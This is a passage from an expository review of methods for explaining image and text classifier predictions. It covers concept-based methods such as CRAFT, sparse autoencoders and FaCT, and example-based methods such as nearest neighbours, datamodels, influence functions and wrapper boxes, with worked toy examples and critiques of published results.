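"Hedge" is a reasonable contributor, but "tail" and "sheep" are harder to explain. Perhaps the network responds to bushes cut into the shape of animals, or perhaps those vectors detect something other than what their labels name. The same ambiguity arises in VGG16, another image classifier, when an "airplane" concept contributes to the prediction "crosswalk". Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the network may be right for the wrong reasons, but the vector labelled "airplane" could equally be one that also responds to something in street scenes.

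The residual averaged 65.9% for scene classification in ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier, so the residual in this example is not unusually large. Zhou and colleagues also apply their method to networks with several layers after the one they explain. For these networks, they replace the fixed class weights with an averaged gradient, which differs from image to image, so each image gets its own basis.

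Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues named in 2020, avoid the residual by changing the network. One part of the model predicts a set of concepts, such as beak shape and wing colour for a photograph of a bird, and a second part predicts the class from those values alone. If the second part is a weighted sum, the logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a bias. The toy classifier is in effect a bottleneck model with three concepts.

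A bottleneck model usually needs concept labels for its training images, although *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) describes some models that take their concepts from text written by a language model. The explanation also applies only to the bottleneck model, so a hospital couldn't use it to learn why its existing network flagged a patient.

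### Concepts found in the activations

Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, and Kumar and Ahuja add that a fixed vocabulary can miss important parts of the computation. Other methods therefore search the activations for concept vectors, which people then interpret. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats these methods as cases of dictionary learning, which looks for a set of vectors that can be combined to rebuild the data.

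An early method, ACE, cut images into segments and grouped the segments by their activations. Each segment could belong to only one group, even if it contained two concepts. Suppose striped segments have activations (3, 0, 1), grassy segments have (0, 2, 1), and a segment with both has (3, 2, 2). Grouping must put the last segment with the stripes, with the grass, or in a group of its own. Two concept vectors, (3, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), describe all three kinds of segment exactly, because the last is the sum of the other two.

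Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, find such vectors with non-negative matrix factorisation. To explain a class, they take the images that the network assigns to it, including those it gets wrong, and cut random crops from them. They put the crops' activations into a matrix A with one row per crop, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² with every entry of U and W at least 0

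The columns of W are the concept vectors, and each row of U holds the amounts of those concepts in one crop. The method requires non-negative activations, which many image networks produce. The amounts can't be negative either, so concepts can only add to one another, and they tend to be parts. For "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts that best rebuild the image's activations.

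To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network on them. It does this many times and computes a total Sobol index for each concept:

Sᵢ = (average variance of the output when only concept i varies) / (variance of the output when all concepts vary)

This works at any layer, because it requires only running the network. However, the result is a share of variance, not of the logit. In the toy case, the index is 2.7² / (2.7² + 1.0²), or about 88%, for stripes and 12% for body. Their shares of the positive contributions are 73% and 27%. When concepts act jointly, the indices can add up to more than 100%, because the index of each concept involved includes the full joint effect.

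Fel and colleagues found that the logit fell faster when they removed concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score. However, Kumar and Ahuja dispute that deletion tests of this kind measure faithfulness.

CRAFT can also break up concepts that are hard to interpret. It takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation on their activations at an earlier layer. To test the results, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, one from a different concept, and asked them to find the odd one out. People without machine-learning experience were right 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the smaller ones. Experts scored 70% and 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would give 20%, so the crops for the original concepts already had something recognisable in common.

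In one paper's opening example, ResNet50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts are "dirt" and "ski pants", which often appear in pictures of people shovelling snow. A list of concepts like this is more useful than a heat map, which could only show that the network responded to the ground and the astronaut's legs.

It isn't clear whether discovered or labelled concepts are easier to interpret. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) compared bases of both kinds on two automatic measures, and each kind did better on one of them.

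### Sparse autoencoders

Matrix factorisation as CRAFT uses it produces a small, separate set of concepts for each class. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of vectors that all classes share, and uses only a few of them for any one representation. It is a small network with two steps. The encoder computes the amounts, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the representation:

u = ReLU(Eh + e)

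ĥ = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, E and e are the encoder's weights and biases, and K is the number of concept vectors. Training adjusts the encoder and the vectors together to reduce the following quantity, averaged over a large set of representations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A newer variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest amounts. In both cases, the residual is h − ĥ, and at the last layer the logit splits exactly as before.

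In the toy case, suppose the autoencoder has vectors of length 1 for stripes, body, grass and striped animal. It can rebuild the query perfectly from stripes, body and grass, in amounts of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.9, which add up to 3.8. It can also rebuild the query perfectly from striped animal, body and grass, in amounts of about 1.27, 0.1 and 1.9, which add up to about 3.27. The smaller sum has a lower penalty, so training favours the combined concept. A lower penalty doesn't guarantee that the vectors match the concepts people would choose.

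### FaCT

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier. The layers after it receive only ĥ, its reconstruction of the original representation. Whatever the autoencoder leaves out can't affect the prediction, so there is no residual term to explain.

The other ingredient is a type of layer called B-cos, which makes the sum exact at any depth. A B-cos unit has no bias. Its weight vector ŵ has length 1, and its output for an input x is:

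output = |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1) × (ŵ · x)

The cosine is larger when x points in nearly the same direction as ŵ, and B is a fixed setting. For any given input, the cosine factor is a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the input's entries. A weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so all the layers after the autoencoder reduce to a single set of weights for that input. Multiplying each concept's amount by its weight gives contributions that add up to the logit, with no bias left over. The layers before the autoencoder reduce in the same way, so each concept can be traced back to the pixels.

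However, the weights change with the input, so an entry can affect the output even when its contribution is zero. For example, if B = 2, ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The first entry contributes all of it. But if the second entry were 0 instead of 4, the cosine would be 1 and the output would rise to 3. FaCT's contributions account exactly for the logit that the network computed, but they don't show what the logit would have been without a given concept.

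Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this second question separately by deleting concepts in order of importance. The logit fell faster when they ranked concepts by FaCT's contributions than by gradients or Sobol indices. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the Sobol indices, because having thousands of concepts limited the researchers to far fewer random samples than CRAFT uses. At early layers, much of the drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image, which the researchers think represent average features. Such concepts act rather like a bias and reveal little about a particular image. FaCT's ranking still did best when the researchers left these concepts in place.

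FaCT uses existing B-cos networks unchanged and trains only the autoencoders. The autoencoder in the last block of ResNet-50 has 16,384 concept vectors and uses 16 at each position in the image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell by less than 3% in every reported network and layer. This drop is measured against the original B-cos networks, so it doesn't include any accuracy lost by choosing B-cos layers.

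Because the classes share their concepts, FaCT can show which concepts contribute to two classes at once. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of basketball players "volleyball". Concepts that seemed to represent a ball, jerseys and bare limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, while two others contributed to only one logit each. CRAFT, which uses separate concepts for each class, found what looked like the same floor concept twice but could not link the two.

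In a study with 38 volunteers, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared 200 randomly chosen FaCT concepts with 60 single channels of a B-cos network. Each channel is one of the network's own activations, measured across the image. Participants saw the ten images that most activated a concept or channel and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the images showed a single, understandable concept. FaCT's concepts scored much higher than the channels at both early and late layers. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the ratings further, by about half a point for early layers.

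The study supports the claim that the autoencoder's concepts are clearer than the network's own channels. It did not compare FaCT with CRAFT or any other concept method, and it did not test whether the explanations helped anyone understand a prediction. Some of FaCT's concepts got low ratings, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues accept that an exact contribution from a concept nobody can interpret is of limited use.

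### What each method needs

All of these methods require access to a network's internals or the means to train a new network. Someone who can only send inputs to a company's model and read its answers can't use any of them.

| Method | Concept labels | Other data | Access and training | Do contributions add up to the logit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Example images for each concept | Random images, and images of the class | Activations and gradients; no retraining | No, it gives a share of images |
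| Interpretable Basis Decomposition | Images with outlined concepts | None | Activations and last-layer weights; no retraining | Yes, with a residual, at the last layer |
| Concept bottleneck model | Usually, for the training images | The task's training data | Train a new model | Yes, if the final step is a weighted sum |
| CRAFT | None | Images that the network assigns to the class | Activations, and the ability to run the later layers; no retraining | No, it ranks concepts by their effect |
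| Sparse autoencoder | None | A large set of inputs | Activations and last-layer weights; train the autoencoder only | Yes, with a residual, at the last layer |
| FaCT | None | A large set of images | A B-cos network; train the autoencoder only | Yes, with no residual, at any layer |

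## Did the retrieved examples produce the prediction?

A set of neighbours has no contributions to add up to the logit, so researchers test its connection with the prediction in other ways. They ask three questions:

- Do the neighbours' labels match the network's prediction?
- Does the prediction change if someone removes the neighbours from the training data and retrains the network?
- Does the system compute its prediction from the neighbours?

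A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. For example, a network's prediction often matches its nearest neighbour's label simply because both are correct.

### Do the labels match?

In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) checked whether a network's prediction matched the label of the single nearest training image, found by cosine distance at several layers. They tested a small network of their own on 1,000 digit images from the MNIST test set and a Wide-ResNet, a standard type of image classifier, on 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10.

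On MNIST, the neighbour rule's rate of agreement with the network rose from 0.962 at the first layer to 0.998 at the last. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.328 at the first layer to 0.756 after the three main blocks of layers, then to 0.877 and finally 0.881. Yadav and Chaudhuri conclude that the last layer is the best place to look for neighbours, because the rule comes closest to reproducing the network's decisions there.

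The MNIST result is weaker evidence than it looks. If a network and a neighbour rule are each right 99% of the time, they must agree on at least 98% of images, however differently they work. Even the first layer, which has done very little processing, reached 96%. The last layer measured also appears to be the one that outputs the logits. Two images with similar logits will usually have the same top class, so neighbours at that layer add little beyond the prediction itself. A harder test would count only the images the network gets wrong, where the two can't match by both being right.

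On CIFAR-10, the nearest image's label differed from the prediction about one time in eight. Anyone shown only that image would see an explanation that contradicts the prediction, as with the horse in the toy case.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that ignore the neighbour's label. The first, consistency, measures how far inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction:

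consistency at x = share of the inputs with x's explanation that also have x's prediction

The consistency of the whole system is the average consistency over all inputs. When the explanation is a single neighbour, the measure compares inputs that have the same nearest training example. Suppose the toy network labels 80% of the photographs nearest to B "horse" and 20% "zebra". Consistency is 0.8 for each photograph labelled "horse" and 0.2 for each labelled "zebra", so the average for B is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

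Consistency can be perfect even when agreement is zero. If the network labelled every photograph whose nearest neighbour is B as "zebra", anyone who knew this could predict the output from the explanation, even though B's own label is "horse".

Sufficiency is stricter, because it also counts inputs that the explanation fits but that received a different one. If "contains a zebra" explains why one landscape is savannah, then every landscape with a zebra in it should get the label "savannah". For neighbours, someone must first decide which inputs an example fits. Dasgupta and colleagues consider two rules:

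- The example fits an input if it is that input's nearest neighbour. Sufficiency then equals consistency, but a person can't check the fit without access to all the stored examples.
- The example fits every input within a chosen distance τ. This is easier to check. A photograph can then lie within τ of both A and B, and count towards B's sufficiency even if its own explanation is A.

Both measures depend on which inputs the system receives. If zebras in long grass are rare, nearly every photograph close to B will be a horse, and B's consistency will be high. The same network would score worse on photographs from a wildlife park where zebras often stand in long grass.

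Consistency is also hard to estimate for neighbour explanations. If an explanation appears only once in the test data, there is nothing to compare it with, and Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator scores it as zero. They prove that when every explanation is unique, no finite sample is enough to distinguish a perfectly consistent explainer from one with a consistency of 0.5. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, but any of its 50,000 training images could be the nearest neighbour. Showing ten neighbours makes the problem worse, because few inputs share all ten. Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier explained by its own neighbours. Its consistency is 1 by definition, but the number of test inputs needed to estimate it accurately grew with k and with the size of the training set.

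Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that the neighbour mattered in training.

### Removing the neighbours and retraining

Yadav and Chaudhuri directly tested whether training on the retrieved examples affected the prediction. They took 500 test images from each dataset and found each image's nearest training images at the last layer. For each test image, they removed the k nearest from the training set, retrained the network from scratch, and checked whether the predicted label changed. They also recorded the change in loss, because the loss should rise if the removed examples had helped the network get the image right.

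| Neighbours removed | MNIST: labels changed | MNIST: mean change in loss | CIFAR-10: labels changed | CIFAR-10: mean change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | +0.009 | 21.2% | −0.407 |
| 5 | 0.6% | +0.019 | 23.2% | −0.446 |
| 10 | 1.0% | +0.029 | 22.8% | −0.342 |
| 15 | 0.6% | +0.024 | 23.4% | −0.075 |
| 20 | 0.8% | +0.034 | 19.5% | −0.526 |

Removing one neighbour from the training set changed a fifth of predictions on CIFAR-10 and hardly any on MNIST. Removing 20 changed no more labels than removing one, so these results may not show that the neighbours matter more on CIFAR-10. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining examples hold enough information to replace the missing ones, unless the test image is noisy or unusual. That could explain the stable MNIST predictions, but not why removing one image out of 50,000 would change so many CIFAR-10 predictions.

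Retraining itself is a more likely cause of the changed labels. Networks usually start from random weights and process their training data in random order, so two networks trained on identical data can label difficult images differently. The experiment had no control in which the researchers retrained after removing random images or removing none, so we can't tell how many labels changed because the neighbours were missing.

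The loss figures also suggest that the changes came from retraining itself. On CIFAR-10, the average loss fell at every value of k, and the loss fell for roughly 70% of the test images. It would be odd if removing an image's closest examples usually helped the network classify it. Perhaps the original network happened to be worse on these images than a typical retrained one. Some of the changed labels may have been corrections, since the count includes changes from wrong to right.

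### Why redundant examples hide an effect

Even with a proper control, a second problem is that the remaining training images may make up for the ones removed. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so removing 20 pictures of cars leaves 4,980. If the network can learn the same things from those, the removal has little effect, just as removing one of two near-identical photographs would.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, dealt with both problems by training an enormous number of networks. They trained 300,000 on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set and recorded each network's margin on each test image, which is the logit for the correct class minus the highest other logit. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula:

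predicted margin = θ₀ + sum of θᵢ over the training images i that were included

The weight θᵢ estimates how much including training image i raises the margin. Training on random halves of the dataset helps with redundancy because about a quarter of the halves lack both copies of a duplicated photograph. Averaging over many networks reduces the noise from retraining.

The formula is surprisingly accurate, given how complicated training is. Its predictions for new random halves of the training set correlated at more than 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on those halves. When Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.96.

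They then looked for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image on average. For 20% of the 300 test images, removing fewer than 40 well-chosen training images was enough. For about half, it took at most roughly 200 to 250, or around 0.5% of the training set. Removing one to 20 images is therefore a weak test for most predictions, even with the best possible choice of images. These figures also make it hard to believe that removing one neighbour reversed a fifth of the predictions in Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment, although the two teams used different networks.

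Ilyas and colleagues repeated the search with other ways of choosing the images, including distance in a pretrained network's representation space. Even with the best of these, they had to remove more than 600 images to cause errors on 20% of the test set, compared with 40 when they used the fitted weights. Removing the closest images was therefore much less effective than removing the images chosen by the fitted weights.

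Similarity is still related to influence. The training images with the largest weights, positive or negative, tended to look like the test image. Those with positive weights tended to belong to its class, while those with negative weights belonged to other classes. In the toy case, the horse B might well have a negative weight for the query, so removing it would make "zebra" more likely. A user shown B as the reason for "zebra" would then wrongly conclude that B had made that prediction more likely.

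These weights describe what a training procedure tends to produce, averaged over many runs. They therefore explain a single network's prediction only indirectly, and estimating them requires training hundreds of thousands of other networks.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example from a single trained network, without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the method from statistics. It works out how the weights would shift if one training example counted slightly less, and then how that shift would affect the loss on a test input. For a training set of n examples, the estimate is:

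change in test loss if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on training example z, which lists how fast that loss changes with each weight, and ∇L(test) is the corresponding gradient for the test input. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more importance to weight changes that barely raise the loss on the other training examples. A positive result means that removing z would increase the loss on the test input, so z was helpful.

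The loss is normally computed for the correct label. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) instead computes it for the label the model predicted, in order to explain predictions that may be wrong. Removing an example with a positive influence score should then make the model less confident in its prediction, and removing one with a negative score should make it more confident.

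A small case shows how influence differs from similarity. Suppose four past patients had identical charts and stayed in hospital for 2, 2, 2 and 10 days. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average, 4 days, for a new patient with the same chart. All four past patients are equally close to the new one, at a distance of zero. With a loss of ½(prediction − actual stay)², the Hessian is 1, and the influence method estimates that removing a patient changes the prediction by (4 − that patient's stay)/4:

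| Patient removed | Distance to new patient | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-day stay | 0 | −1.5 days | −2 days |
| One 2-day stay | 0 | +0.5 days | +0.67 days |

The estimates are rough because each of the four patients is a large share of the data. In this example, the error shrinks as the training set grows. The patient who stayed 10 days has the most influence because the model fits that case worst.

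Koh and Liang show the same effect in logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The formula there becomes:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × s × (1 − p(z)) × (1 − p(test)) × (x(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ x(z))

The x's are the inputs, and each p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The sign s is +1 if the two labels match and −1 if they don't. Only the last factor resembles a measure of similarity, and even that depends on the rest of the training data through H⁻¹. The factor 1 − p(z) is near zero for an example that the model classifies confidently and correctly, so a close neighbour of that kind can have almost no influence, while a more distant outlier has a lot. Yadav and Chaudhuri mention the opposite complaint, that influence functions tend to return outliers, which users may find hard to relate to the query.

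Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and found a training 7 that made the model less sure that a test 7 was a 7. A similarity score based on pixels can't find such a case, because pixel values are never negative and so every training image with the same label appears to help. This comparison used raw pixels, so it doesn't show how well distance in a deep network's representation would have worked.

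The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. Deep networks don't meet these conditions. Koh and Liang compared the formula's estimates with the measured effects of removing training examples from MNIST. For logistic regression, the estimates closely matched the measured effects for the 500 most influential examples. They also reported a match for the 100 most influential examples in a convolutional network, but in that test they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again. This avoids much of the noise of retraining from scratch, but it makes the test narrower because the network has already learned from the removed example.

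Yadav and Chaudhuri expected influence functions to find examples that mattered more than the nearest neighbours. Removing the most influential examples changed no MNIST labels and 19% to 23% of CIFAR-10 labels, much the same as removing neighbours. However, the two experiments weren't comparable, because to save computation the one on influence functions used only 100 test images, searched only 1,000 training images, and retrained only the last layer. A random 1,000 images out of 50,000 would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 20 most influential. Yadav and Chaudhuri blame the small search for the lack of a difference, so their result doesn't show that neighbours are as influential as the examples a full influence-function search would find.

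Image generators provide better evidence that similarity and influence overlap. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) pairs generated images with training images known to have influenced them. Standard measures of image similarity ranked these training images above random ones much more often than chance. But the paper warns that visual similarity is not the same as influence, and it uses the pairs to train a measure designed for attribution.

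### When the neighbours do make the prediction

Matching labels or a large effect on training wouldn't show that a network used the retrieved examples to make its prediction. An ordinary network doesn't use them this way, and Dodge suggests that this alone might make case-based explanation a bad idea unless the classifier is k-nearest neighbours or something similar. His full argument has four parts: people seem to dislike such explanations, distance is often a poor guide to relevant similarity, a few cases are weak evidence for a strong claim about the system, and developers can't always store or show the training data. In the third part, he discusses explanations that contradict the prediction, which happened for 16% of the test cases in the earlier study of reoffending.

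The 16% figure comes from *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), which used a logistic regression to predict reoffending from race, age group, seriousness of the charge, number of prior convictions and juvenile record. The matches were identical to the defendant on all of these, so a poor measure of distance cannot explain the contradictions. They arise because logistic regression gives each category a single weight fitted to everyone in the data, so its prediction for a small group can depend more on people outside the group than on those in it. But this was a simple model with a few features, and we cannot infer from the 16% how often a neural network's neighbours would contradict its prediction.

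Matches that contradict the prediction can also be useful. Dodge and colleagues expected a low share of supporting matches to reveal cases near the decision boundary, where a small change to a defendant's record would reverse the prediction. A judge might reasonably want to know that, whether or not the classifier used the matches.

Letting the neighbours make the prediction answers Dodge more directly. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a language model for a task as usual, then discard its final decision step. They store the training examples' representations from the layer just before that step and classify each new text by a majority vote of its five nearest neighbours. These five examples determine the output, so the explanation is sound in Kulesza and colleagues' sense.

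Su and colleagues tested this with three language models on two tasks. ToxiGen asks whether a statement is toxic, and e-SNLI is a version of the SNLI inference task. The table gives the accuracy of the original models and the change, in percentage points, from using the neighbours' vote:

| Task | Language model | Original accuracy | Change with neighbours' vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | BART | 80.9% | +0.7 |
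| ToxiGen | DeBERTa | 82.8% | +1.0 |
| ToxiGen | Flan-T5 | 81.4% | 0.0 |
| e-SNLI | BART | 90.3% | +0.1 |
| e-SNLI | DeBERTa | 91.8% | −0.8 |
| e-SNLI | Flan-T5 | 90.9% | −0.6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so any loss of accuracy is small. With DeBERTa, however, the share of toxic statements that the system caught fell from 73.9% to 68.3%, a change that a moderator would notice but that can't be seen in the accuracy figures. A larger share of the statements it flagged were toxic. Both changes were significant.

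The method also requires the system to keep its training data and be free to show them to users, which Dodge considers a serious restriction where records are private. Su and colleagues state explicitly that the neighbours explain the wrapper's decisions, not those of the original network it replaces.

Faithfulness also requires showing all five neighbours. In one example from Su and colleagues, the vote classified a statement as benign although its nearest neighbour was labelled "harmful", so showing only that neighbour would have been baffling. They suggest a shorter explanation could use the nearest few examples whose majority matches the prediction. This would look more sensible but would hide the votes against the prediction.

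In the same paper, Su and colleagues kept the language model and its representations fixed and removed the nearest examples supporting each prediction, one at a time, until the vote changed. The median number removed was 211 on ToxiGen and 77.5 on e-SNLI. When one neighbour is removed, the next closest takes its place, and it usually has the same label. So even when the system is built to predict from five examples, removing those five will usually leave the prediction unchanged. A removal test can therefore show that examples were necessary, but not that the system ignored them.

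The wrapper makes only the final step transparent. The language model still determines which texts lie close together, and it learned to do so from the whole training set. If a user successfully contests one of the five examples and the developer deletes it from the store, it will no longer vote, but it will still affect the representations until someone retrains the language model without it.

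## When does closeness in representation space mislead?

Even when a system predicts from its neighbours, someone has to choose how to measure distance, and an ordinary distance can rank the wrong examples first. In the toy case, the network predicted "zebra", but the nearest training example was a horse.

### Directions that the classifier ignores

Ordinary distance does not depend on the last layer's weights. Zebra A is far from the toy query only because they differ in grass, which has a weight of zero. Horse B is closer, even though it differs from the query in stripes, which have the largest weight.

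One remedy is to multiply each coordinate by its weight before measuring distance. This replaces each representation with a list of contributions to the score:

| Point | Stripes | Body | Grass | Distance to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0 | |
| A (zebra) | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (zebra) | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.32 |
| B (horse) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.1 |

The two zebras now come first, and the horse comes last by a wide margin.

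*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) applies this idea in its COLE method, which pairs a network with a nearest-neighbour "twin". The twin searches the same training data, comparing examples by how much each unit contributes to the prediction. If the chosen layer feeds straight into the logits, each contribution is the unit's activation times its weight for the predicted class. If there are layers in between, COLE estimates the contributions with a saliency method such as DeepLIFT, which works backwards from the output and divides it among earlier units.

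Agreement here is how often the twin's prediction matched the network's. On seven tabular datasets, average agreement was 0.911 for an unweighted search and 0.990 with DeepLIFT contributions. Across five image tests, it was 0.849 with activations and 0.996 with contributions. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10 with features from a large network trained on other photographs, where agreement rose from 0.705 to 0.984.

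These figures make the method look better than it would in practice, because Kenny and Keane first removed every training example that the network misclassified, which a hospital using such a system normally could not do. They removed the examples to compare the weightings cleanly. They report that leaving them in made agreement worse but hardly changed the ranking of the weightings.

High agreement is also partly built into the method. In a network with several outputs, the method multiplies each example's activations by the weights for that example's predicted class, so examples with different predictions get different weights and tend to end up farther apart. According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), the resulting neighbours have the same predicted class as the query and similarly important features. The agreement scores support the claim about class but don't test whether the features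 are similarly important.

Using different weights for each class can also hide borderline examples. Suppose the toy score is the difference between two logits, 2 × stripes + body − 2.5 for "zebra" and −1 × stripes for "horse". Two photographs have a body value of 1.0 and no grass, and their stripes values are 0.51 and 0.49. Their scores are 0.03 and −0.03, so the network labels the first "zebra" and the second "horse" even though it barely distinguishes them. The contributions of stripes and body to the predicted class's logit are (1.02, 1.0) for the zebra and (−0.49, 0) for the horse, a distance of 1.8. A search by these contributions would probably leave out the horse, though a user might well want to see it. Applying the same weights to every example, as in the table above, avoids the problem.

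For networks that need a saliency method, errors in the estimated contributions limit the quality of the search. Poché and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether saliency methods capture what happens inside a network. They also see no clearly best way to define similarity.

Weighting does help with Dodge's objection that the same distance can matter more in some places than in others. A short move may change the prediction near the decision boundary but not far from it. Direction matters too. Moving the toy query 0.38 in the direction that lowers its score fastest takes the score from 1.2 to zero, but moving it along the grass axis has no effect on the score.

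### Which shared property mattered?

Even with the right examples in front of them, viewers have to guess what the examples have in common with the query. This is a problem even when the model itself is a nearest-neighbour classifier. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that calling such classifiers interpretable is too simple, because each neighbour may have hundreds of features and nothing indicates which ones were important. They study two kinds of explanation that do:

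- A sufficient reason is a set of the input's features that guarantees its class. Any other input with the same values for those features gets the same class, whatever its remaining features are.
- A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different class, preferably one as close as possible to the original.

Suppose a classifier gives the toy query the label of its nearest training example, using ordinary distance. It answers "horse" because B is nearest, so showing B is a completely faithful explanation. The query and B have the same body value and nearly the same grass value, and most viewers would assume the horse-shaped body mattered. But lowering the query's grass value from 1.9 to 1.2 makes A the nearest example and changes the answer to "zebra". The stripes value would have to rise from 0.9 to more than 2.6 to have the same effect, which is well beyond any stored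 example, and no realistic change in the body value would be enough. If stripes and body can only range from 0 to 1, the grass value of 1.9 is by itself a sufficient reason for the answer "horse".

In an MNIST example from Barceló and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labels a handwritten digit as a 4, and the nearest training image is another 4. Changing 13 of the 784 pixels in the classified image changes its label to 9. Those pixels show how a 4 differs in shape from a 9, which the neighbour alone does not show.

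Finding these explanations can take a lot of computation. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard with every distance studied, so nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast in the worst case as the number of features grows. An algorithm can find the closest counterfactual in polynomial time with straight-line distance and a fixed k, but this problem is also NP-hard if distance is the sum of the absolute differences between features. In practice, for k = 1, solvers handled datasets with hundreds of features in under two minutes.

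These explanations are easy to read when the features are pixels or entries in a patient's record. In a network's representation, the features are activations, and "activations 17 and 301 were sufficient" is useful only if those activations have known meanings. Marking the regions that two images share can narrow down the possibilities, but it can't distinguish between properties of the same region, such as its colour and shape.

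### What different layers and measures retrieve

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 ways of choosing the most relevant training example. They used two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular ones, with both logistic regression and deep networks, and set three minimum requirements:

- In the model randomisation test, a measure should rank the training examples differently for a trained network and for one with random weights. Otherwise it reveals little about the trained network.
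- In the identical class test, the top example should belong to the class that the model predicted.
- In the identical subclass test, the top example should also belong to the same subclass. The researchers randomly merged each dataset's original classes into two, so that cats and lorries might both be in class A, and trained models to predict only the merged class. They then checked whether a cat's top example was another cat.

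The table shows the average success rates for some of the measures. The dot product is cosine similarity without dividing by the vectors' lengths, and the gradients are of the loss, as in influence functions.

| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
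| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine between gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Searching the last hidden layer was much better than searching the raw input for finding an example of the right class, but no better for finding the right subclass. Searching all the hidden layers together found the right subclass more often. On some datasets, however, this search ranked the training examples in much the same order with random weights as with trained ones. An explanation that captures more detailed similarities may therefore depend less on what the network learned.

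Influence functions and the dot product did badly for a similar reason. Both multiply the lengths of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, so a very long vector can score highest even when the angle is nearly 90°. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions repeatedly selected the same few training images, which had unusually large gradients, for test images of many classes. This is evidence against using influence functions to find similar examples, but it doesn't show that they fail at their intended purpose.

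The researchers recommend the cosine between gradients, which did best overall, but its class score is less impressive than it looks. For a linear classifier, they show that the measure splits into two factors:

similarity = cos(error on query, error on training example) × cos(query, training example)

The error is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label vector, which has 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With two classes, two examples' errors point the same way if their labels match and in opposite directions if they don't. The calculation uses the predicted class as the query's label, so if the inputs have positive cosines, the top example must have the predicted label, whatever the model has learned about the features. The error factor alone did no better than chance on subclasses, so the subclass score of 0.753 is better evidence than label agreement that the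 full measure finds examples that resemble the query.

Hanawa and colleagues intend the two class tests to measure plausibility. They worry that users would stop trusting a correct model if its prediction for a picture of a cat were explained with a picture of a dog. But if the network does place the cat closest to a dog, a measure that avoids dogs hides this fact. The randomisation test is their only test of faithfulness, and it is weak because a measure can depend on the network without reflecting how the network reached its prediction.

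### Neural collapse

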